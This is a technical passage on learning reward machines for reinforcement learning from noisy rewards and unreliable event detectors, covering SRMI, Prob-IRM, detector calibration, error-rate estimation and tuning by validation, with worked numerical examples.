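The sample bound does not limit the time needed to find the best hypothesis. Angluin and Laird prove that minimising disagreements is NP-hard even for rules that list conditions that must all hold. They show that an algorithm for minimising disagreements could also find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link, which is a standard hard problem.

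Even without noise, it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton of a given size fits the data. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) proves that this remains true for a single recorded run with only two possible inputs and two outputs. The result covers Mealy machines, the type of automaton to which reward machines belong. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) shows that it is also NP-hard to find an automaton within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the smallest, where *n* is the sample size and ε is any positive number. A tree with a branch for every trace requires no search and is already within a factor proportional to *n*.

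Many methods designed to withstand noise are statistical-query algorithms, which rely on estimated frequencies rather than individual examples. Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* that an automaton with 2*N* + 1 states can compute whether a chosen subset of *N* bits contains an odd number of ones. Such parity functions are known to be hard for statistical-query algorithms to learn, so automata in general are too.

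All of these are worst-case results. A solver may still work for an automaton with five states, and Diochnos notes that a class of rules can be learned efficiently even when minimising disagreements cannot be done efficiently. Angluin and Laird give the example of a method that learns certain logical formulas by testing each clause separately against the data instead of searching for the best whole formula.

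### Rewards that vary within a known range

The bound on reward noise, by contrast, determines which machines the learner accepts. In Corazza and colleagues' mining task, the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market while avoiding traps. Gold pays 1 on average and platinum 1.1, but individual payments vary. A stochastic reward machine represents this variation by giving each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with the same average rewards on every event sequence lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the learner only has to get the averages right.

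The learner knows a dispersion bound *b*, which is half the width of the widest reward distribution. Corazza and colleagues justify this by noting that sensors often come with a stated measurement error. A trace is consistent with a machine if, at every step *i*,

|*r*ᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ *b*

where *r*ᵢ is the observed reward and μᵢ the machine's average for that transition. There is no allowance for exceptions, so a single reward outside the range makes the trace a counterexample. The algorithm, SRMI, works as follows:

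1. The agent acts under its current machine and stores every trace.
2. When a trace is inconsistent, SRMI adds it to a set of counterexamples and tries to repair the machine by shifting its average rewards, without changing its states or transitions.
3. If no shift works, a constraint solver looks for the smallest machine consistent with all the counterexamples, as in exact learning.
4. SRMI sets each transition's average to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards recorded for it, using only traces that are consistent with the machine.

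The midpoint suits symmetric noise. For asymmetric noise, SRMI keeps a second copy of the machine with ordinary averages and trains the agent on that copy.

A simpler method repeats each counterexample many times, averages the rewards and gives the averages to an exact learner, but it requires the agent to reproduce the same trace on demand. In the paper's crop-farming test, where traces rarely recur, this method got stuck trying to collect five samples of each.

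SRMI's guarantee requires any two reward distributions that fit inside one interval of width 2*b* to have the same mean, so that noise cannot hide a difference between averages. Uniform rewards on [0.1, 0.2] and on [0, 1] violate this condition, because the first range lies inside the second and the means are 0.15 and 0.5. Uniform rewards on [0.1, 0.9] and on [0, 1] are acceptable, because both have mean 0.5 and the learner does not need to separate them.

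Under this assumption, and if the agent keeps trying some random actions, SRMI converges in the limit to a machine with the correct averages, and the agent's behaviour becomes optimal. As with ISA, the proof shows that SRMI never returns to an arrangement of states and transitions it has abandoned, so it eventually settles on one. If a transition in that final machine mixed rewards with different means, their combined range would be wider than 2*b*. The agent would then eventually receive two rewards more than 2*b* apart, and SRMI would reject the machine.

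The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The proof also needs episodes of at least 2^(*M*+1) × (*T* + 1) − 1 steps, where *M* is the number of environment states and *T* the number of states in the true machine. For ten environment states and a five-state machine, that is 12,287 steps.

### What a wrong bound does in the mining task

The effects of a wrong bound are derived here from the consistency condition, not measured in an experiment. Suppose the payment for either ore can vary by up to *w* up or down, and rewards close to both ends occur. Gold then pays between 1 − *w* and 1 + *w*, and platinum between 1.1 − *w* and 1.1 + *w*. One average can cover a set of rewards only if the highest and lowest are at most 2*b* apart.

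If *b* is less than *w*, the rewards for delivering gold will eventually differ by more than 2*b*. Once two identical event sequences have received rewards that far apart, no machine of any size is consistent with both, and SRMI's solver would keep adding states forever. With uniform noise and *b* = 0.8*w*, there is a 93% chance that 20 identical gold deliveries include such a pair. Before that happens, the solver may add states to separate deliveries that differ only in their blank steps.

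If *b* is at least *w* but less than *w* + 0.05, a single average can cover either ore's rewards but not both ores' rewards together, because their combined range is 2*w* + 0.1. The learner must eventually separate the ores, though this can take longer as *b* increases. For example, if the noise is uniform with *w* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, three deliveries of each ore are more likely than not to include two rewards that no single average can cover. If *b* = 0.14, this takes about 17 deliveries of each.

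Once *b* reaches *w* + 0.05, a single average of 1.05 is within *b* of every payment for either ore. The machine no longer needs separate states for carrying gold and carrying platinum, so the search for the smallest machine tends to merge them. No later delivery can contradict the merged machine. The agent then treats the ores as equally valuable and fetches whichever is quicker to deliver, although platinum pays 10% more.

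A much larger bound removes the rest of the task. Visiting the market without ore gives a reward of 0, and one average can cover both that and the highest platinum reward if *b* is at least (1.1 + *w*)/2, or 0.6 when *w* = 0.1. A single-state machine that assigns a reward of about 0.6 to every market visit, with or without equipment and ore, is then consistent with everything the agent sees.

The margin of 0.05 is half the difference between the average payments, whatever the value of *w*. If *w* is 0.02, the learner can overestimate it threefold and still tell the ores apart. If *w* is 0.5, an overestimate of 10% is enough to make the learner merge them.

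SRMI uses a single noise bound for the whole machine, so even a correct bound can be too loose. Suppose a third ore's price varied by 0.3 in each direction, while gold and platinum varied by 0.1. The correct bound would be 0.3, well above the 0.15 at which gold and platinum merge. This case violates the paper's assumption, which Corazza and colleagues believe holds in a large class of practical problems.

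SRMI tolerates a discrepancy based on its size, not how often it occurs. In the running example, an ordinary delivery earns 1 and a delivery during an alarm earns −1, so one average reward is within *b* of both only if *b* is at least 1. With any smaller bound, one delivery of each kind is enough to rule out the four-state automaton, however rare alarms are. But a single detector error counts just as much. If a false coffee report makes a failed trip look identical to a real delivery, as in the earlier example, the rewards are 0 and 1, and no machine is consistent with both unless *b* is at least 0.5.

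## Noise rates estimated from detector statistics

The bounds described so far are assumptions about noise made in advance. For event errors, a designer can instead test a detector and count its mistakes. Prob-IRM relies on such measurements, so an inaccurate one can change which parts of the task the learned automaton includes.

### Testing a detector on labelled steps

The test needs someone to establish what really happened, for instance by watching video of the robot and marking the steps on which it picked up coffee. Comparing these labels with the detector's readings gives four counts: hits, misses, false reports and correct silences. From these,

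sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses)

specificity = correct silences / (correct silences + false reports)

Both are proportions from a finite sample, so each needs a confidence interval. Wilson's interval is a standard choice that works well for small samples and for proportions near 1. If a share *p* of *n* cases came out right, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

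Suppose someone labels all 20,000 steps of the running example and finds that each detector caught 90% of the real events.

| Proposition | Real occurrences | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (goal traces only) | 600 | 540 | 87% to 92% |
| Obstacle | 190 | 171 | 85% to 94% |
| Alarm | 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |

The alarm detector's miss rate could be from 2% to 40%. Labelling more quiet steps would not narrow this range, because only the steps on which an alarm actually started count towards sensitivity. Specificity is much easier to estimate. If the alarm detector fired falsely on 1% of the other 19,990 steps, the interval for its specificity runs from 98.9% to 99.1%. This interval is a little too narrow if false reports cluster in certain places or episodes. Resampling whole traces instead of single steps gives a more realistic interval.

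To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points, the tester needs about 380 real alarms. If one alarm occurs per 100 episodes, that takes 38,000 episodes. Setting off the alarm on purpose takes fewer episodes. This is valid because sensitivity doesn't depend on how often alarms occur, but the staged alarms must be as hard to detect as real ones.

Labelling only the steps on which the detector fired takes even less work, but it measures a different quantity, the share of reports that are real, and can't reveal any misses.

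### From a report to a probability

A detector can fire for two reasons. Either the proposition holds and the detector notices, which has probability sensitivity × prior, or the proposition does not hold and the detector fires anyway, which has probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior). The prior is the probability that the proposition holds before anyone looks at the reading. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a report is real as the first case's share of the total:

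P(real | report) = sensitivity × prior / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

In the worked example of Parac and colleagues, 2 of 108 squares have a coffee machine, and the detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the grid, the robot is at a coffee machine on 200, and the detector reports 198 of them. It also reports a coffee machine on 106 of the other 10,600 steps. Only 198 of the 304 reports, or 65%, are correct, even though the detector is right 99% of the time, because steps without coffee outnumber steps with coffee by 53 to 1. The absence of a report is far more reliable, since only 2 of the 10,496 steps without one are at a coffee machine.

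The next table changes one input at a time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Prior | Probability that a coffee report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 in 108 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2 in 108 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2 in 108 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 2 in 108 | 27% |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 2 in 108 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 in 20 | 84% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 in 500 | 17% |

Changing specificity by one percentage point changes the result here by 17 points, while even a large error in sensitivity hardly affects it. If the designer enters a specificity of 0.99 and the true value is 0.95, Prob-IRM keeps a coffee report in 65% of its samples, although only 27% of such reports are real.

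This problem gets worse as the proposition gets rarer. An alarm starts on 10 of the 20,000 steps in the running example. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, an alarm report has a 5% chance of being real, so Prob-IRM would delete a genuine report from about 95% of its samples. For an alarm report to be as credible as a coffee report, the detector's specificity would have to be about 0.9997, or roughly five false alarms in the whole data set. A false-alarm rate this small is hard to measure. If the labelled sample contains ten real alarms, all detected, and five false ones, the estimated chance that a report is real is 67%, with an interval from 42% to 85%.

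### Calibration when the robot's behaviour changes

Parac and colleagues set each prior from how often the proposition occurs in the environment, which in their example means counting squares. This is right for a robot that visits every square equally often. But a trained robot that collects one coffee per 20-step trip has a prior of 1 in 20, while a wandering robot that passes a coffee machine once in 500 steps has a prior of 1 in 500. The same detector report then has an 84% chance of being correct for the trained robot and a 17% chance for the wandering one. Because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns, its prior also changes during training.

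A detector's probabilities are calibrated if they match the real frequencies. For example, coffee is present on 80% of the steps where a calibrated detector gives it a probability of 80%. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) defines as the average gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency among cases with that prediction. An analyst estimates this error by sorting predictions into bins and comparing each bin's average prediction with the share of its cases in which the event occurred.

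The expected calibration error is an average over all steps, so it can hide a serious error when the proposition is rare. When the earlier detector, with an assumed specificity of 0.99 and a true one of 0.95, reports coffee, the assigned probability is 65% but should be 27%. However, it reports coffee on only 7% of steps, and the probability is almost exactly right on the others, so the expected calibration error is under 3 percentage points. Checking calibration only on the steps where the detector reports coffee is safer.

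A designer who knows the detector's error rates can update the prior without new labels. The correction that Hanada and Futami apply to noisy labels implies that

share of real events = (share of reports − false-report rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 304 coffee reports in 10,800 steps, the estimated prior is exactly 2 in 108. If the robot starts seeking coffee, the share of reports rises and so does the estimated prior. The method requires constant error rates, but they may change if the robot now approaches the machine from a new angle.

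The formula also fails for the alarm. A detector with a specificity of 0.99 reports an alarm on about 1.05% of steps, and nearly all of these reports are false. If the designer assumes a false-report rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimated frequency of real alarms triples, and if the designer assumes 1.1%, the estimate is negative.

### Learning a map of the propositions

Verginis and colleagues use detector statistics to clean up the readings before they learn the automaton. Their method treats each proposition as a fixed property of a place, such as whether a square has a coffee machine, so it can combine readings from many visits. They then learn the automaton from the cleaned-up readings with the exact SAT-based method of Xu and colleagues, which has no error tolerance.

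1. The agent holds a belief for every square and proposition, which is the probability that the proposition holds there. The beliefs can start out uninformative.
2. It marks a proposition as true on a square if the belief is at least 0.5. These marks form a map, from which the agent reads off its traces instead of using the raw detector output.
3. At every step, it updates a second copy of the beliefs with the new detector readings by Bayes' rule.
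4. When a trace contradicts the current reward machine, it stores the trace and learns a new machine.
5. After each episode, it compares the two copies of the beliefs. If they have moved too far apart, it adopts the newer copy and discards the reward machine, the stored traces and the learned action values.

The restart in the last step is necessary because the agent recorded the old traces with an outdated map, and correcting the map makes those traces unusable.

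The updates in step 3 are easiest to follow as odds. A report multiplies the odds that a proposition holds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and a silence multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, each report multiplies the odds by 4 and each silence divides them by 4. After three reports and one silence, in any order, even odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

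Step 5 compares the copies using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For each square and proposition, the method measures how far each of the two beliefs lies from their average, then adds up the results. Verginis and colleagues set the restart threshold at 10⁻⁵, which is very strict. A belief near 50% on a single square exceeds it by moving only about half a percentage point. Restarts stop once the beliefs settle near 0 or 1, where further readings barely change them.

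Verginis and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy if the map becomes correct after finitely many episodes and stays correct, and episodes meet the minimum length required by SRMI's proof. For the map to become correct, the detector must fire at different rates depending on whether the proposition holds. If the rates are equal, a reading carries no information and the beliefs never change. When the rates differ, the paper supports convergence with simulated updates for 500 random pairs of rates in each of four cases, but does not prove it.

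### Which sensors the experiments covered

The first experiments used 75 floor plans from a collection of real house layouts. The agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen, and its detectors reported room types. In two settings, a neural network trained on other floor plans supplied the detectors' probabilities of firing. In two more, the experimenters drew these probabilities at random, from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.4 to 0.5. In a fifth, the agent never updated its random initial beliefs.

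Half of the runs had succeeded after 40,000 to 49,000 training steps with any of the four kinds of updating, and after 190,000 without updating. The 190,000 figure excludes 12 floor plans on which the search for a reward machine took unreasonably long. On a harder task with rooms to avoid, the agent without updates never obtained a reward machine.

Two grid worlds covered a wider range of sensors. One was an office task with coffee, mail and an obstacle, and the other was a five-stage stair-building task. The table shows, over ten runs, the median number of training steps until success and the average number of times the agent adopted a new map.

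| Sensor | Office: steps | Office: new maps | Stairs: steps | Stairs: new maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 776,000 | 1 | 1,435,600 | 1 |
| Always wrong | 776,000 | 1 | 1,242,800 | 1 |
| Random, 0.1 to 0.9 | 818,300 | 2.8 | 1,531,200 | 3.6 |
| Random, 0.4 to 0.6 | 737,600 | 5 | 1,825,600 | 6.8 |

Sensor quality made little difference in the office. Verginis and colleagues explain that this is because the map settles after about 500 updates, while learning to act takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

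The agent succeeded with the sensor that is always wrong because it knew this and inverted every reading. In every setting, the experimenters simulated readings that matched the error rates given to the agent, so they never tested a wrong estimate. Verginis and colleagues leave that case to future work.

The updating rule suggests that a wrong estimate of the noise rates is sometimes harmless. Suppose a coffee detector fires on one in five visits to an empty square. An agent that assumes a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 multiplies the odds of coffee by 9 after each report and divides them by 9 after each visit without one. The odds fall by a factor of 729 every five visits, and the map correctly shows the square as empty. An agent that assumes a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99 multiplies the odds by 60 after each report, but only cuts them to about 40% of their value after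 each visit without one. The odds then rise by a factor of 1.6 every five visits, and the map eventually shows coffee on every empty square.

Errors that repeat are more dangerous. If a reflection triggers the obstacle detector every time the robot crosses a certain square, and the agent assumes rates of 0.8, ten visits raise the odds of an obstacle there to over a million to one. The method also can't represent the alarm in the running example, because an alarm starts at some moment and isn't tied to a square. Verginis and colleagues list propositions that change over time as another open problem.

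### Cut-offs and trained classifiers

The cut-off of 0.5 works for Verginis and colleagues because each belief combines many readings. A cut-off is fragile when applied to single readings, because a detector that reports only yes or no gives all its reports for a proposition the same probability, so any cut-off accepts either all of them or none. At 80% confidence, a cut-off of 0.7 therefore worked for Parac and colleagues, but one of 0.9 did not.

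In the example with rates of 0.99, even a cut-off of 0.5 would fail. Coffee reports have a probability of 65% and pass, but office reports have a probability of 48%, so no trace would contain an office visit. If the designer underestimated the coffee detector's specificity by one percentage point, coffee reports would drop to 48% and be lost too. Prob-IRM avoids this by keeping the probabilities.

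A cut-off can also create a loophole for the agent. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained agents on known reward machines with unreliable detectors. In one environment, an agent drives down a road to fetch a package and receives a delayed penalty for running a red light. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it enters the intersection in reverse. An agent whose detector turned each prediction into a yes or no often reversed through red lights, because it couldn't represent the possibility that it had just run one.

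Most of the Prob-IRM experiments used simulated sensors with error rates the experimenters chose. In one ablation, Parac and colleagues replaced them with linear classifiers trained on labelled observations from 1,000 random episodes. A classifier's F1 score combines the share of its reports that are real with the share of real events it detects. Over ten runs, the F1 score averaged 0.94 for coffee and 0.95 for mail, but 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the obstacle. In the worst run, the obstacle classifier scored 0.40.

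With these classifiers, Prob-IRM no longer reached the best possible performance on the coffee task. It did only slightly worse than an agent with a correct, handcrafted automaton, which also fell short of the best. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from acting on poor readings, not from learning the wrong automaton.

An F1 score is not enough to set the inputs of Prob-IRM. An obstacle classifier with a score of 0.59 might catch every collision while 58% of its reports are false, which would fill successful traces with false obstacle reports. It might instead make no false reports but miss 58% of collisions, which would leave those collisions unexplained.

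### Repeated readings in one place

Prob-IRM treats every reading as a separate chance that the event occurred. In the earlier example, the robot standing still therefore reached a belief of 1 − 0.35³ ≈ 0.96 that it had coffee, where 0.35³ is the probability that all three reports are false.

The correct belief depends on the source of the errors. If a stain on the wall triggers a false report every time, three reports are no stronger evidence than one, and the belief should stay at 0.65. If the detector's errors are independent from step to step, three reports about the same square are strong evidence, and Bayes' rule gives odds of about 18,000 to 1. The value 0.96 is wrong in both cases, and would be correct only if a coffee machine could appear or vanish independently at each step. The same arithmetic affects the traces that Prob-IRM learns from. If the robot spends three steps on a square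 that causes false reports, 96% of the sampled traces will contain a coffee pickup that never happened.

An agent can learn to exploit an updating rule that treats repeated observations as independent. Li and colleagues describe a mining robot that can't tell gold from pyrite and must bring gold to a depot. When it digs on a square with a 30% chance of gold, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.3. A second dig there raises it to 0.51, and after *k* digs it is 1 − 0.7^*k*, although digging again can't change whether the square has gold. In training, agents with this updating rule dug on one square repeatedly. In another environment, an agent had to clean a kitchen whose condition it couldn't see from the entrance. It often stayed at the entrance while its belief that the chores were done kept growing.

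The rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. A reward machine usually has no edge from "carrying" back to "start", so once an uncertain report has moved part of the belief to "carrying", later evidence that the machine was empty can't move it back. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that independent updating can fail even with the best possible detector if the agent can't fully observe its surroundings.

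In a small grid, updating the belief only on the first visit to each square is enough. For larger worlds, Li and colleagues train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to predict the probability of each reward-machine state directly from the whole history of observations and actions. The network can therefore learn that repeated readings of one place are related. Agents using it learned about as fast and performed about as well as agents with perfect detectors. On 100 test episodes in each world, the network also predicted the state more accurately than the other methods.

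This remedy requires true labels. Li and colleagues trained their networks on 2,000 episodes from each of three worlds, with every step labelled with the correct propositions and reward-machine state. In two of the worlds, they kept training on the agent's own episodes, which removes the mismatch between random and trained behaviour but needs more of the same labels.

The network also predicts the states of one particular reward machine, so an agent still learning its automaton would have to retrain the network every time the automaton changed. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may occur too rarely to provide enough training data. In the running example, 2,000 episodes would contain about 20 alarms.

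### Estimating error rates without true labels

When the true labels are unknown, a single detector's firing rate can't separate real events from false reports. A coffee detector that fires on 3% of steps could be perfect, or there could be no coffee and every report could be false. Several detectors for the same proposition provide more information, because how often they agree can indicate how accurate they are. If their errors are independent given the truth, they agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same event.

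Hanada and Futami estimate the noise rates of two detectors, following a method for medical tests that Hui and Walter published in 1980. The method needs two groups of cases, with the event more common in one group than in the other, such as steps near the kitchen and steps elsewhere. In each group, the analyst records how often each detector fires and how often both fire together. This gives six numbers for six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each detector, and the share of real events in each group.

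Let δ₁ and δ₂ be each detector's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the shares of real events in the two groups. Between the groups, the detectors' firing rates differ by δ₁(μ₁ − μ₀) and δ₂(μ₁ − μ₀). Within a group, the covariance of the two readings, which measures agreement beyond chance, is δ₁δ₂μ(1 − μ). Dividing each covariance by the product of the two differences cancels the detectors' properties and leaves

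μ₀(1 − μ₀)/(μ₁ − μ₀)² and μ₁(1 − μ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀)²

These two known values determine μ₀ and μ₁, and the error rates follow. Hanada and Futami prove that the solution is unique if both detectors are better than chance, the groups differ, each group contains events and non-events, and each detector has the same error rates in both groups. Steam in the kitchen that blinds a camera would violate the last condition.

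With three detectors, the groups are unnecessary because the eight possible patterns of readings have seven independent frequencies, which match the seven unknowns. The standard method goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two alternating steps. One uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that each event was real, and the other uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates.

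Suppose coffee is present on 20% of time steps, all three detectors currently have rates of 0.9, and two of them report coffee while the third does not. Bayes' rule gives a 69% chance that coffee is present. The next step of the method counts this reading as 0.69 of a miss by the third detector and 0.31 of a false report by each of the other two. The method repeats both steps until the rates stop changing.

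The Dawid-Skene method can be much more accurate than a majority vote when misses and false reports have different rates. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three annotators per item, drawn from a pool whose members missed real cases more often than they reported false ones. Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, and majority vote recovered 79.4%. The items were balanced between the two classes, so the simulation did not test rare events.

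A small labelled sample can make up for a missing third detector. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to only two classifiers and starts it from 400 human-labelled items.

This method requires the detectors' errors to be independent. Three copies of the same detector always agree, so the method would estimate an error rate of zero for all three. Detectors that share a camera or training data tend to make the same errors, so their estimated error rates are too low. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) examines this problem for language models, which often learn from the same text and so may make the same mistakes. Without independence, the data give only a range for the error rates.

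When events are rare, the estimates are imprecise even if the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose two alarm detectors each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. In the running example's 20,000 steps, both would fire together on about eight of the ten real alarms and, by coincidence, on about two other steps. The estimated sensitivities would rest on these roughly ten joint reports, so they would be no more precise than estimates from labelled data.

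The method can also discount a detector that is right when the others are wrong. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applies it to safety ratings on which people legitimately disagreed and finds that it treats minority views as annotator error. Alarm detection is only partly similar, because whether an alarm occurred has a single true answer. But if a microphone picks up an alarm that two cameras almost never register, the method may well count the microphone's correct reports as false.

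## Tolerance tuned by validation

To tune the tolerance by validation, the designer learns an automaton at each of several tolerances and keeps the one that performs best on data the learner has not used. Performance can be measured by the automaton's agreement with held-out traces or by the return (the total reward in an episode) of an agent trained with it. Validation avoids the need to calculate the tolerance from the noise rate, which is not enough even when accurate, because the share of traces that disagree with an automaton also depends on the task and the automaton.

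### Agreement with held-out traces

The procedure for held-out traces has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the traces at random, say 200 of 1,000.
2. Learn an automaton from the other traces at each candidate tolerance.
3. Run each automaton on the held-out traces and count how often it disagrees with the stored outcome.
4. Choose the tolerance with the fewest disagreements, and use it to learn a final automaton from all the traces.

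If the learner draws several samples from each trace, as Prob-IRM does, the traces have to be split into training and validation sets before sampling. Otherwise, samples of the same trace end up in both sets, and an automaton that has memorised errors looks accurate.

The held-out outcomes may be wrong too. Suppose each one is wrong with the same probability *e*, and the automaton is wrong about a fraction *d* of traces. The formula behind Angluin and Laird's fewest-disagreements rule then gives

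expected disagreement = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*d*

The rule does not need a limit on the number of states when it is applied to held-out traces. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, describe the noisy error as a "damped" version of the true error and note that the same hypothesis minimises both. The designer can therefore rank the candidates without clean outcomes or even the value of *e*.

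Damping shrinks the differences, and noise makes each measurement less precise. The table compares the running example's five-state automaton with the four-state automaton that lacks the alarm branch.

| Outcome-error rate *e* | Disagreement with the alarm branch | Disagreement without it | Difference | Standard error on 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
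| 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.157 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

At *e* = 0.05, an automaton that has learned its training errors and misjudges 5% of new traces would have a disagreement of 0.095. That is more than six standard errors above the correct automaton's, so validation easily detects it. Omitting the alarm branch adds only slightly more than one standard error. If the designer tested that automaton and the correct one on separate sets of 1,000 traces, chance could easily reverse their order.

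Testing both automata on the same traces helps a lot, because they then differ only on the alarm deliveries. But a held-out set of 200 contains only about two alarm deliveries, and about one time in ten it contains none. If ties go to the smaller automaton, validation drops the alarm about 15% of the time. Cross-validation holds out each fifth of the data in turn, so it tests on all ten alarm deliveries.

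A common rule of thumb is to select the simplest model whose held-out error is within one standard error of the lowest. This makes losing the alarm much more likely. On 200 traces, the standard error is about 0.015, so the rule would usually remove the alarm even when the direct comparison favours keeping it.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, are more optimistic about small validation sets. They prove that, with 99% confidence, a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 noisy examples overstates its accuracy on the noisy distribution by at most 0.048, and they conclude that such a set is reliable for choosing between models. That is precise enough when classifiers differ by many percentage points, but the alarm branch accounts for only 0.009 of accuracy. Shrinking the bound to that size would take about 28,000 traces.

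Tuning by validation also tends to favour simpler models as noise increases. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, prove that random label noise increases the variance of a model's measured error. In their tests on four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees as they added noise. This is sensible if the goal is overall accuracy, but a simpler model can easily lose a branch that affects 1% of traces.

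Holding out data also leaves less for learning. Kearns and colleagues bound the extra error that a held-out set can cause, compared with any other selection method. Apart from a term that shrinks as the held-out set grows, the bound is large only if the learner improves abruptly between the reduced sample and the full one, which can happen with automaton learners. In the running example, Prob-IRM discards a dead-end sample unless it has about four copies, so setting aside a fifth of the traces can remove the evidence for a whole branch.

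### When held-out traces give the wrong ranking

The formula assumes every outcome is equally likely to be wrong. In general, a trace that the automaton misjudges adds 1 − 2*r* to the expected count, where *r* is the error rate for that kind of trace. If failures and successes have different error rates, both below one half, the correct automaton still ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of classes. But their theorem assumes a perfect classifier is among the candidates, and a designer may have to choose among automata that are all somewhat wrong.

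When the two label-error rates differ, validation can rank automata in the wrong order. Suppose the log records 30% of failures as successes and 2% of successes as failures. Automaton A wrongly rejects 1% of traces, all of them real successes, which adds 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0096 to its disagreement with the log. Automaton B wrongly accepts 2% of traces, all of them real failures, which adds 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. Validation selects B, although B makes twice as many mistakes and rewards failed traces.

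Errors concentrated in one kind of trace can make a wrong automaton fit better than the correct one. In the two earlier examples, mislogged alarm deliveries or false alarms had this effect, and the four-state automaton fit better. Holding out traces for validation does not help, because they come from the same log and detectors.

Held-out traces also reflect how the agent behaved when it recorded them. An agent that already obeys the alarm keeps its coffee, and its alarm episodes end as incomplete traces. Both automata are valid for those traces, so a designer who validates only on recent recordings from such an agent has no evidence that the alarm branch matters.

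Research on neural-network classifiers supports validation with noisy labels, with some reservations. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) argues that accuracy on noisy held-out data reliably predicts accuracy on clean data, and recommends stopping training when the noisy accuracy starts to fall. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), however, most methods did better when tuned on clean validation labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) measures the accuracy lost through noisy validation by comparing the test accuracy of the model it selects with the best test accuracy reached during training. For a task automaton, a person could check the outcomes of only the held-out traces, which takes far less work than checking every trace. This would correct errors in those outcomes but not in the detectors' readings.

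### The return of a trained agent

To tune by return, the designer learns an automaton at each tolerance, trains an agent with it, and measures the agent's average return over new episodes. The rewards in this test must come from the real outcomes, because an automaton that counted every episode as a success would get a perfect score if it supplied the rewards itself.

Unlike a count of disagreements, return weights each mistake by how much it hurts performance, and it measures what the designer ultimately wants from the agent. But evaluating a candidate by return requires at least one full training run, and several if results vary between runs.

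A rare event barely changes the average return. Suppose an agent's episodes end in the same proportions as the running example's traces, with 600 successes, 190 collisions and 10 alarm deliveries per 1,000. Its average return is 0.400. If it kept the coffee during alarms, those ten episodes would earn 0 instead of −1, and the average would rise to 0.410. The standard error over 1,000 episodes is 0.025. The designer would have to test each agent on about 51,000 episodes for the difference to reach two standard errors.

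An agent that succeeds in every episode without an alarm has a steadier return, and about 2,000 episodes for each agent would be enough. But results also vary between training runs. Parac and colleagues average their grid-world results over five sets of maps and attribute the weaker result on their hardest task, at 80% sensor confidence, to one difficult run. If one run in five fails completely, the average falls by 0.2, which is twenty times the effect of the alarm.

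A larger penalty makes the event easier to detect in the average return. If the penalty for an alarm delivery were 50 instead of 1, the two agents' returns would differ by 0.5, or about three standard errors over 1,000 episodes. The difference grows fiftyfold, but the number of standard errors grows only about eightfold, because rare large penalties also make the average vary more.

Tuning by return can also select an automaton that describes the task less accurately. In the earlier coffee test with three noisy detectors, it would have selected the learned automaton over the correct handcrafted one. The learned automaton is a good choice for training with those detectors, but its higher return does not show that it describes the task correctly.

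### How Prob-IRM was tuned

Parac and colleagues tuned Prob-IRM by random search on the coffee task, then kept the same settings in all their experiments, including WaterWorld, where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. They drew the penalty budget, which sets the weight of unexplained examples relative to the automaton's length, from 100 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about half the draws fell below 1,000. The search also tried seven relearning thresholds from 0 to 2 and four weights for the artificial traces. They fixed the minimum penalty at 2 and the number of samples per trace at ten in advance.

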